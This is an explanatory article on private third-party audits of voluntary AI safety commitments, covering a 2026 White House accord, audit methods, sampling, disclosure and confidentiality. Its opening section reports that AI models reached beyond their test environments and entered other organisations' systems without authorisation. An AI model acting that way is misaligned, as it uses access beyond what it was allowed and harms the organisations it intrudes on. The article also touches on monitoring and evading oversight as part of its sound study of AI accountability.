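# Private third-party audits of voluntary AI safety commitments

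## What a private audit of a safety commitment is

In a private audit of an AI safety commitment, an outside body checks whether an AI developer is keeping a promise it made about safety. The audit is private because the report goes only to the company, its board or a few readers the company has chosen. The promise is voluntary because no law required the developer to make it. Companies in other industries have bought such audits for decades. The idea became central to American AI policy in the autumn of 2026, when six companies promised at the White House to work with outside auditors.

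### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises about "frontier" models, the most capable models of the day. "Super intelligence" here is only Trump's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that he ordered federal agencies that same day to use it instead of the usual term. The signing followed a series of disclosures that models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

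The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signatories' promise of "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer is internal controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that serve a commitment and that an auditor can test. These controls are meant to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as their makers intend, both during training and after release, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also meant to keep the models from hacking into systems. In the second layer, an internal team at each company makes sure the controls work. In the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses whether they do. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company corrects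 the failures they find, which auditors call remediation.

The board committee is the only named reader of the external auditor's report. The National Law Review found nothing in the Accord that requires companies to publish audit reports, and no rules on what an auditor must report or disclose, or on who counts as independent. The passages quoted in The Tribune do not forbid publication either, so a company can presumably release its report if it wants to. Keeping reports private by default is odd, because the signatories also declare that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, yet the public has no right to read the reports.

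The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no federal requirement or penalty and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. Signing was also voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories did, however, write that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the document in many ways as a path towards a standard of self-regulation.

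On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which the White House then announced. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put their controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also made a softer promise, that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord. *EUA* (2026), from the Brazilian daily Folha de Pernambuco, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards on how to audit internal controls.

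The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, and the standards for the audit itself have no reported date. So the first auditors will probably have to start by agreeing with the company on exactly what to check. None of the reported milestones is a finished audit.

### Earlier promises

Companies had made similar promises at the White House before. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* commits the seven to testing their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Some of the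 July pledges called for third-party oversight but, as the journalists O'Brien and Miller noted, did not detail who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account, and the Accord does not either.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Typically the developer names the capabilities that worry it, such as help with making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards it will have in place once a model crosses that threshold. Anthropic had already published one in 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In some places the law now requires part of what these frameworks contain, so that part is no longer voluntary there. The frameworks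 are much easier to audit than the 2023 pledges. If a company promises to have a given safeguard running before a model passes a given threshold, an auditor can check the company's records to see whether it did. A promise to do "internal and external security testing" is harder to audit because almost any testing would satisfy it.

The 2023 pledges give some idea of what happens without an auditor. In November 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the sixteen signatories it contacted had explicitly said they would keep their commitments. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean they had broken theirs. Google and Salesforce had published updates on their progress, and MIT Technology Review had found improvement in cybersecurity and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to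 make a model misbehave), but less in public reporting about what the systems could do. FedScoop could not tell whether the companies had taken any of these steps solely because of the pledge. Sixteen months after the first signatures, outsiders who wanted to know whether a company was keeping its word were still relying on the company's own updates and its press office.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

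An auditor can check whether a company does what its safety commitment says (a compliance audit) or whether the commitment would be enough to limit the risk if the company kept it (an adequacy audit).

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for the ability to break into computer systems before releasing it to customers. Over a year it releases five models. The auditor finds five sets of test results, each dated before the model's release and signed as the policy requires. The auditor's finding, the recorded conclusion on whether the company met the commitment, is clean, and the company passes its compliance audit. Now suppose that one of those models had broken into somebody else's systems while the developer was still testing it, much as Anthropic's models did in the cases it disclosed in 2026. Keeping a promise to test models before release does nothing to contain them during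 the tests, so the same policy fails an adequacy audit.

The opposite happens too. A company can have an excellent policy in a drawer and staff who have never opened the drawer.

The two audits also need different evidence. A compliance auditor compares the text of the commitment with records, interviews and tests of the controls, and two competent auditors of the same company should agree most of the time. An adequacy auditor has to judge how dangerous the models are and what would stop them, and specialists disagree about both. A company that dislikes an adequacy finding can therefore reply, often in good faith, that the auditor misjudged the risk, but it has much less room to dispute a compliance finding based on a missing test record.

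The Accord's third layer is mostly a compliance audit. The external auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The signatories promise "robust" controls, but nothing in the text The Tribune quotes requires the auditor to judge whether they are robust. The minimum standards due in January may set how strong the controls must be at least, depending on who writes the standards and how strict they are.

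This matters for explaining why companies comply, because a developer that fears a bad compliance finding can avoid it either by doing what it promised or by promising less next time. Both give a clean report. A reader could tell which the developer did only from an adequacy audit or by comparing this year's promise with last year's.

### Who reads the report, and how much of it

Readers of an audit report differ mainly in what they can do about a bad one. Managers can repair the failure directly, but it also embarrasses them. The board can overrule or replace management, which is presumably why the Accord sends the reports there. Staff cannot order a repair, but engineers who learn that a safeguard does not work can press for a fix, refuse to continue working, or tell someone outside the company. A customer, such as a bank that runs its software on the model, can make the repair a condition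 of the contract. An insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover. A government can open an investigation or propose a law. Members of the public can do none of these things themselves, but they can put pressure on all the others.

A private audit can reach several of these readers. A company might show the report to its insurer and to one government agency under a promise of confidentiality, and the audit would still be private. It would also be private if only two managers read the report and filed it away. These two arrangements may have very different effects, so it is always worth asking who has the report.

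How much the company tells everyone else is a separate choice, and it runs by degrees:

| Degree of disclosure | What outsiders learn | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, not even that an audit took place | Whether anyone has checked the promise |
| Notice | That an audit took place, perhaps also who did it and what it covered | Whether the company passed |
| Result | The overall conclusion, such as a pass or a fail | How demanding the audit was, and what went wrong |
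| Summary | The main findings and the company's response | Whether the summary is fair to the full report |
| Detailed report | Methods, evidence and a finding on each commitment, usually with sensitive passages blacked out | What the blacked-out passages contain |

Some readers may see more of an audit than others. For example, an insurer may hold the detailed report while the public has only a notice. Who reports the result also matters, because one line from the auditor is worth more to an outsider than a page from the company about its own performance.

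The December dates give outsiders something close to notice of the Accord companies' audits. Outsiders know that each company should have an auditor by the end of the year and can ask questions if one does not, but nobody has promised them anything further. The National Law Review expects that the public may have to rely on the companies' own word about whether they passed. Even bare notice is of some use, though, because people who know that an audit took place can ask why a company says nothing about it afterwards.

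When an auditor reports a broken promise only to the board committee, the company has to pay for a repair and perhaps delay a release, but outsiders won't know if it does neither. Views differ on what would make a company comply. One view is that the audit is enough, because most failures are oversights and directors will want them corrected once they hear of them from a competent outsider. Another is that an audit costs money and takes engineers' time, and a company whose controls are in good order gets through it faster and spends less. Advocates of publication argue that companies keep their promises when customers, investors and voters can see whether they have kept them. Others hold that none of this will work unless a breach brings a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a contract.

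## How an audit of a safety framework is carried out

AI developers and auditors have not yet agreed on a standard way to check whether a company follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) offers a detailed proposal, which covers only compliance audits. It borrows from financial and security auditing and sets out the choices a developer would face at each step. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission audits of this kind when the paper appeared.

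Before releasing a model, a developer may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model's risks are acceptable. Suppose the developer argues that the model has extensive knowledge of biology, but that its safeguards stop it from helping anyone make a pathogen more dangerous. This may be true at release but no longer true three months later, because users find new ways around the safeguards and the company keeps changing the model. So the developer promises in its safety framework to keep the safety case accurate after release, and hires an auditor to check whether it does.

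### Choosing the auditor

Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm on their knowledge of AI, their experience with risk management and compliance audits, their reputation, and their ability to handle sensitive information. No kind of firm is strong on all of these.

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) are rated low on AI and high on everything else. They audited every company in the S&P 500 in 2017 and have worked for banks and defence contractors. An accountant could easily check whether the developer held the meetings its policy requires, but would struggle to judge whether a recent change to the model had undermined the safety case.

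Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, know the models well and already work with the developers. But they are small, and had no experience of compliance audits when Homewood and colleagues rated them. Security auditors such as NCC Group understand technical systems and are used to keeping secrets, but they mostly look for ways to break into systems and have less experience of how a company decides to release a model. Law firms are good at internal investigations, especially interviewing staff, and legal privilege may protect what they learn. However, few know much about frontier AI, and they rarely have to turn a company's policy into testable steps.

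The other two kinds of auditor are management consultancies and small firms that audit AI products. The consultancies offer little that the Big Four lack. The small firms know more about AI but have less experience guarding valuable secrets. All these ratings are the authors' judgement, and METR employs at least one of the authors.

An accounting firm and an evaluation organisation can carry out the audit together. The accounting firm can lead and hire the evaluation organisation as a subcontractor, or the developer can contract with each separately. Each firm may assume the other has checked something, so it helps if one lead auditor is responsible for the whole result, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends. In the example, the developer hires an accounting firm, which brings in an evaluation organisation to examine the technical evidence.

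### Turning a promise into controls

"Keep the safety case accurate" is not yet something an auditor can test. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

The cheapest way to audit a safety framework is to grade each commitment as written, either as pass or fail or on a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Outsiders can easily follow the result because each grade corresponds to a line in the published framework. But two auditors may well disagree about whether a safety case is "accurate", and engineers can't tell from a grade of "partially compliant" what they need to fix.

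A company can instead write a control framework, which states an objective (the outcome required to keep the commitment) and lists controls that serve it. The company, or a firm it hires, writes the framework and puts any missing controls in place before the audit.

The third way is a maturity framework, which describes five levels of quality for each process. At the lowest level staff improvise, and at the highest they work as well as anyone in the field. Companies often aim for the third level, where the process is fully defined and consistently followed. A maturity framework suits complicated work like forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous capability, but it is laborious. Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance audit needs, since the company must describe several levels when only one of them counts as compliance.

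Homewood and colleagues use the safety case to illustrate a control framework. In their example, the objective is to keep the safety case accurate after the company deploys the model, and the five controls below serve that objective. Beside each control are examples of tests an auditor could run.

| Control | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Two team members act as safety-case monitors | Ask both what they did last month, and compare their answers with the document's edit history |
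| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | Pick past incidents and trace who heard about each one, and when |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Draw user reports at random and check where each one went |
| The company reviews its threat model (its account of who might cause harm with the model, and how) every quarter | Read the records of all four reviews |
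| Staff hold a check-in meeting on the safety case after each release | Compare the list of releases with the minutes |

The auditor marks each control "yes" or "no". A "yes" can mean that the control exists or that it works, and a serious auditor tests for both. For example, a company can appoint two monitors by naming them in a document, but the control works only if they do the job. Five working controls make it more likely that the safety case is accurate but do not prove it, so the auditor still has to read the safety case and compare it with what the company has learned since release.

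The company also has a lot of influence over the result at this stage, because if it wants an easy audit, it can write controls that are easy to pass. Homewood and colleagues worry too about controls so rigid that staff keep following them after the risks have changed.

### Gathering the evidence

The auditor can draw on four tiers of evidence, each more revealing than the last and usually more sensitive. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as process documents, internal reports and approval emails, shows how the company puts those intentions into practice. The auditor gathers operational evidence by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and following a task from start to finish. Technical evidence comes from the models and the computers that run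 them, and includes test results, system logs and the auditor's own experiments.

In the example, the organisation chart names the two safety-case monitors, and a process document describes how product managers should pass worrying user reports to them. The auditor then interviews staff and learns that one monitor moved to another team in May and that nobody replaced her. The document's edit history shows no changes between May and August. An auditor who had stopped at the first two tiers would have reported no problems.

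Interviews are useful only if employees speak openly. They may fear retaliation, worry that speaking to an outsider breaches their contract, or hold back if their pay depends on a release going ahead. Some may move awkward conversations to channels the auditor can't trace. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear instructions from management about what staff may say. The effort seems worthwhile, because there is evidence from other audits that employees sometimes tell an auditor about problems they have not told senior management.

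If a company refuses without good reason to hand over something the auditor asks for, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could pass by withholding the one record that would have made it fail.

### What a sample can detect

Product managers at a large developer might handle thousands of user reports a year, more than an auditor will read, so the auditor samples them. Suppose the managers lose one safety-relevant report in ten. A random sample of five such reports has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one that was lost. With 25 reports, the chance is 93% (1 − 0.9^25).

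If a control fails in a share *p* of cases and the auditor samples *n* of them, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so rare failures are much harder to catch. If managers lose one report in fifty, an auditor who samples 25 cases has about a 40% chance of seeing a failure, and needs about 149 cases for a 95% chance. Even one lost report matters for safety because it may describe how to get past the safeguards.

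By the same arithmetic, a small sample with no failures is weak evidence that a control works. A control that fails 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in five cases. If the auditor checks 25 cases and finds no failures, they can rule out only failure rates above about 11% with 95% confidence. A board that reads "we found no exceptions" should ask how many cases the auditor checked.

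The auditor doesn't need to sample controls that are carried out only a few times a year. If threat-model reviews are quarterly, for example, the auditor can read the records of all four.

Homewood and colleagues do not suggest how many cases to sample. They have the auditor test a random set of the controls under each objective, which adds a second chance of missing a problem. If one of five controls is broken and the auditor tests two, there is a 40% chance of picking the broken one. If that control fails in a tenth of all cases and the auditor looks at five, the chance of discovering the problem falls to 0.4 × 0.41, or about 16%.

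All these figures assume that the auditor has a complete list of cases, draws from it at random, and recognises a failure on seeing one. If the company picks the cases, the calculation is invalid. If users sent some reports to an inbox that nobody logged, no sample from the list, however large, will include those reports.

### From the finding to the repair

Suppose the auditor samples 25 safety-relevant reports and finds three that never reached the monitors. One of the three describes a way of phrasing questions that gets past the biology safeguard, so the safety case has been wrong since the phrasing began to work.

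The auditor writes a draft, and the company can correct factual errors before the report becomes final. Brundage and colleagues favour this step, provided the auditor records the company's objections and how they were resolved. Here the developer shows that one of the three lost reports duplicated another that did arrive, so the auditor changes the count to two. The finding is then roughly that the control on user feedback did not work in two of 25 sampled cases, one of the two monitor posts was empty from May, and the developer did not keep the safety case accurate.

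The board receives the full report. It covers the items that Brundage and colleagues list: what the auditor examined, what they left out and why, how confident they are, what they concluded and how they got there. For the feedback control, the board should learn that two failures in 25 gives only a rough estimate of the true failure rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

In remediation, the developer first has to block the trick and correct the safety case, to deal with the consequences of the failure. It then has to appoint a new monitor and have software forward safety-relevant reports automatically, to repair the controls that let the failure happen. Three months later, the auditor draws a fresh sample to see whether the repair worked. Another 25 cases would be a weak test, since a control that still failed a tenth of the time would have a 7% chance of passing. If 59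 cases showed no failures, the auditor could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 5%.

Meanwhile, the developer may have another model ready for release. Homewood and colleagues give it three options: continue as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in some key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The actions could include training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it to the public. The developer should name the actions and key areas before the audit, when it does not yet know which rule could delay its plans. If the developer in the example has listed safety-case upkeep as a key area, it must hold back the new model until it complies there.

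Delaying a release gives managers a strong reason to fix the problem, but it also tempts them to fix it quickly and badly. Homewood and colleagues would also let the company avoid some fixes by acting only on the auditor's findings it agrees with. To bind itself, a developer would have to give up that choice in advance.

### When to audit, and how thoroughly

A company can commission audits whenever it likes, at fixed intervals, or in response to events such as a planned release or a serious incident. If the company picks the moment, it can wait until everything looks good. Fixed dates prevent this, though staff may tidy up just before the auditor arrives and relax afterwards. An audit tied to a release takes place when the risk is about to rise, but it may delay the release, and a company that releases nothing for a long time can go unaudited.

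Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check parts of a developer's work more often the faster they change. An auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they occur, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. The researchers also want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, if an audit finds no problems with a model in January and the developer then connects the model to new tools, the finding is weak evidence about the model people are using in March.

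Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages. The lightest and the heaviest look like this:

| Choice | Minimalist version | Comprehensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural only | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Detailed control framework |
| Disclosure | Say publicly that an audit took place | Publish a summary and share detailed results privately with key outsiders |
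| Response to a breach | No delay | Delay certain actions until compliant in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The middle package adds an evaluation organisation, procedural documents, staff interviews and a light set of controls. It includes yearly audits and delays to certain actions over a few key areas. Homewood and colleagues believe leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the middle package for their first audit.

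In the example, the two extremes would give opposite results. A minimalist auditor would see the two monitors on the organisation chart, read management's signed statement that they update the safety case, and grade the commitment as met. The company could then truthfully announce that an outside firm had audited its compliance. Only an audit that included interviews and records would find the missing monitor and the lost reports. Companies can mix the packages, but some combinations make no sense. For example, a detailed control framework is of little use to an auditor who may read only board minutes and organisation charts.

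### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough an audit was, since an auditor who spent three weeks reading documents and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no breach. Their idea of an audit is broader than Homewood's, covering adequacy as well as compliance. It also examines the whole company, because safe behavior in a public model is little evidence of how a riskier model that only employees can use will behave.

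| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months on one system; mostly outside access to the model, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside key systems, internal records, interviews across several teams | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
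| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

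Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. Level 1 is a poor fit for a compliance audit because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between documents and practice, which was the problem with the safety case. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would probably discover that a monitor had left. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of that year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. The price of an audit rises steeply with each level.

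The kind of testing matters as well as the amount. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group through which the Accord companies are coordinating, distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing a model by other methods. An outside assessor can confirm the work by re-running the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. The assessor can also check whether the tests measure what they should. A quiz on pathogens, for example, might measure only knowledge of microbiology and not the ability to build a weapon. A third option is to check the whole argument, from evidence to conclusion, for weak steps. When testing by other methods, which the Forum calls a robustness assessment, the assessor designs new tests or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would.

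In the example, an assessor who re-ran the developer's original biology tests might get the same reassuring results, because the prompts did not include the trick that gets around the safeguard. An assessor who tried to break the safeguard might find the trick, with some skill and luck. But a failed attempt proves little, since a better attacker might still succeed. Re-running a test is also difficult because the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model, and models can give different answers to the same question.

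Confirming a developer's reported work is closer to a compliance audit, because it can establish whether the developer did the work and reported it correctly. New tests are more useful for judging adequacy. The Frontier Model Forum says its account does not cover AI auditing in general. Its methods can supply technical evidence for an audit, but someone still has to check whether the monitors did their job.

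### When the wording defeats the auditor

The example works because the developer made a firm promise. Google DeepMind made a similar one in version 2.0 of its framework, where it wrote that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, it wrote only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release.

An auditor can test the first wording by looking for the red-teaming results, the revised threat models and the changes they led to. Under the second, a company that never updates its safety case can still be compliant if nobody decided that an update was necessary. The auditor in the example would therefore have no breach to record, even if they had the lost reports.

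*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared the two versions as part of a study of twelve companies. It scored each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power, and it scored commitments worded with "may" lower than those worded with "will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 51%.

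Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, so these totals do not measure how well companies behave. Companies lose points for leaving a subject out as well as for being vague about it. The scoring also involves judgement, and Anthropic has replaced the version they assessed. The results on individual criteria are a better guide to what an auditor could test. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds on dangerous capabilities. Many wrote of "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone trying to cause harm, without saying how much help is meaningful.

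Some companies wrote precise promises. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for its commitment to evaluate models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Anthropic scored 100% on the same criterion. An auditor can check the three-month rule by looking at the dates of the evaluations. Promises about schedules seem easier to make precise than promises about how much danger is acceptable, but a company can keep to its schedule while its models become more dangerous.

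Few of the companies had promised an outside check of the whole framework. G42 scored 90% on external audit for promising annual audits. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework. Anthropic scored 75% for audits about once a year, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%.

When a commitment is vague, an auditor can report that there is not enough information to decide whether the company complied. Homewood and colleagues also propose that auditors list the commitments that need clearer wording, so that the company can rewrite them as rules with a trigger and a consequence. For example, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. It could instead state the conditions under which it must seek that input.

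A control framework can make a vague commitment precise enough to test. For example, an auditor can test "may be updated if deemed necessary" once the company writes down who decides, how often and on what evidence. But a company may keep its controls private even when its safety framework is public. An outsider who hears that the company passed then doesn't know what standard it was tested against.

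### Keeping the company's secrets

An auditor with enough access to find real failures will see things that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would pay for. The most valuable are the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A description of the company's security would help a thief steal them. Outside firms bring a real risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

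The precautions for protecting the company's confidential information come mostly from other industries. The company can vet the auditor's staff much as it vets its own, and give each of them access only to the files their task requires. The most sensitive papers stay in a supervised reading room, where staff check documents in and out and escort visitors. An access log records which files each person opened, so the company can check it after a leak. Brundage and colleagues add monitored, company-issued laptops for auditors and "clean teams" like those that examine confidential records before a merger. Members of these teams stay out of any decision in which the information could create a conflict of interest.

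The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret from the company, because a developer that sees them can train the model to answer them, which makes the test useless. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to agree not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. Software can run the auditor's test on the company's model without revealing the test to the company or the model to the auditor. OpenMined, which develops such software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems outside normal use.

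A non-disclosure agreement can add protections that locks and logs cannot, by specifying what information the auditor may use, keep and disclose, and by making the auditor liable for a breach. It can also allow limited sharing, such as letting a large customer read a redacted report if the customer agrees to keep it confidential.

Legal privilege is a stronger protection with a narrower purpose. In many countries a company can refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers, even to a court. If a law firm runs the audit in order to give legal advice, privilege may cover its interviews and conclusions. This matters to a developer because a report that describes a danger could later help a plaintiff show that the company knew about it and did nothing. Privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as the lost user reports, from discovery. A company can also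 lose privilege by showing the report to outsiders, so a developer that relies on privilege has a legal reason to limit who reads it.

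## The view that confidential audits are enough

A developer may let only a few people read its audit because its directors think the audit works better that way, rather than because they fear lawsuits or want to protect trade secrets. If most broken promises are mistakes, the people who can correct them work at the company, and they may learn more from an auditor who has promised to keep the findings confidential. The case for this view rests on several mechanisms, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold.

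### Staff, auditors and candour

An audit can improve compliance before the auditor arrives. Homewood and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer, which found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and later research suggesting that audits also make people feel more accountable to colleagues, managers and auditors. A company can also check itself first and fix what it finds. In the safety case example, someone listing the monitors for the auditor would probably notice that one of the two posts was empty.

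This works only on people who think the auditor might look at their own work. Managers who know that a small sample will probably miss a rare failure can relax. Preparing for a visit also helps with some promises more than others, because staff can fill a post or hold an overdue meeting in a week but need longer to strengthen a weak safeguard. The research comes from other fields, so it is a poor guide to how much an AI developer would improve.

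Auditors also find failures that managers have missed. People who run a process every day stop noticing its gaps, and bad news gets lost before it reaches managers. Employees may tell the auditor instead, according to Tynan (2005), cited by Homewood and colleagues. Managers who would want to fix a problem need no further pressure once they know about it.

The auditor has to examine the right things, though. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes an inspection that missed problems at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In summer 1984, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, examined how managers ran the plant. They did not detect the weaknesses behind a later series of equipment failures and operator errors that disabled the feedwater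 system, which helps cool the reactor. The NRC then replaced these inspections with ones that examine the hardware itself. An auditor who reads an AI developer's policies but never tests a safeguard could miss weaknesses in the same way.

Defenders of confidentiality also argue that people speak more freely when nobody will publish what they say. Officials of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, told GAO that if the public could read INPO's reports, plant staff would be less open and companies would become defensive to protect their finances and reputation. Companies would then aim only to meet the legal requirements. INPO also measures plants against a standard of excellence, so its reports list many shortcomings that break no rule, and outsiders might mistake these for dangers.

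Confidentiality addresses the company's fear of the public. An engineer may be more afraid of her manager, who reads the report, or may think that speaking up will change nothing. Homewood and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Balafoutas and colleagues found that employees may be dishonest as a group when they share a reward. Employees who own shares in an AI developer have such a reward when a release raises the company's value. Confidentiality therefore produces candour only if the company also protects people who speak up and earlier complaints have led to changes.

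### What directors must do once they know

A director who has read that a safeguard does not work cannot later claim that she was not told. This carries some legal weight in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated. Delaware's courts have held since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any system for learning about problems, or if they have one and knowingly fail to use it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

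In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sued its directors after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers knew of positive tests for listeria, but according to the complaint the board had no system for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. A board committee like the one in the White House Accord would largely answer that kind of claim. It would also make it easier to accuse directors of ignoring a warning, because a report in the committee's files is good evidence of what they knew.

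Shareholder lawsuits are a weaker threat than they sound. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement, and courts dismiss most of these suits early. Shareholders also have to learn of the finding, which usually happens only after something has gone wrong. Delaware judges also treat ignoring illegal conduct differently from taking a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to oversee the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, because that exposure was a business risk.

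Breaking a voluntary safety promise may also count as a business risk. It becomes a legal matter where a statute requires a developer to follow its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counts three states that have passed laws on safety frameworks (ARI, 2026).

A confidential report may not stay confidential in court. Under the federal rules, a party to a civil suit can usually demand any relevant, unprivileged document if the demand is proportionate. The company cannot refuse merely because it promised the auditor secrecy, though a judge can restrict who reads the document. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the security firm Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. A federal court in Virginia still ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The court thought the bank would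 have commissioned much the same report for business reasons, and the bank had given it to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant.

A board that expects plaintiffs to read the audit report one day has a reason to fix the failures it describes, but an equally good reason to prefer a vague report. The board's greatest legal risk comes from commissioning a frank audit and then ignoring it. It can avoid that risk by fixing the failures or by not commissioning a frank audit at all.

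### Outsiders who read in confidence

An insurer, a customer or a competitor can react to a report that the public never sees. But an insurer has power over a developer only if the developer needs cover and the insurer can judge the risk, and neither is certain for AI. Brundage and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that insurers were retreating from AI cover as the risk of multibillion-dollar claims grew. An insurer that has left the market cannot reward a good audit with a lower premium. Others have moved towards offering AI cover, such as the AI Underwriting Company, which has published a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

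A large customer can press a company to fix what a confidential audit finds only if it has another supplier to go to and cares about the particular failure. A bank will care if a model leaks its data, but it may not much mind that the same model could help somebody grow a pathogen. Competitors will apply pressure only if they lose something when another company fails. Otherwise, they might even be pleased. Nuclear operators did stand to lose from each other's failures, and they built a system of confidential audits for that reason.

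### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had concluded that obeying federal rules was not enough and urged the industry to set and enforce higher standards itself. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since then.

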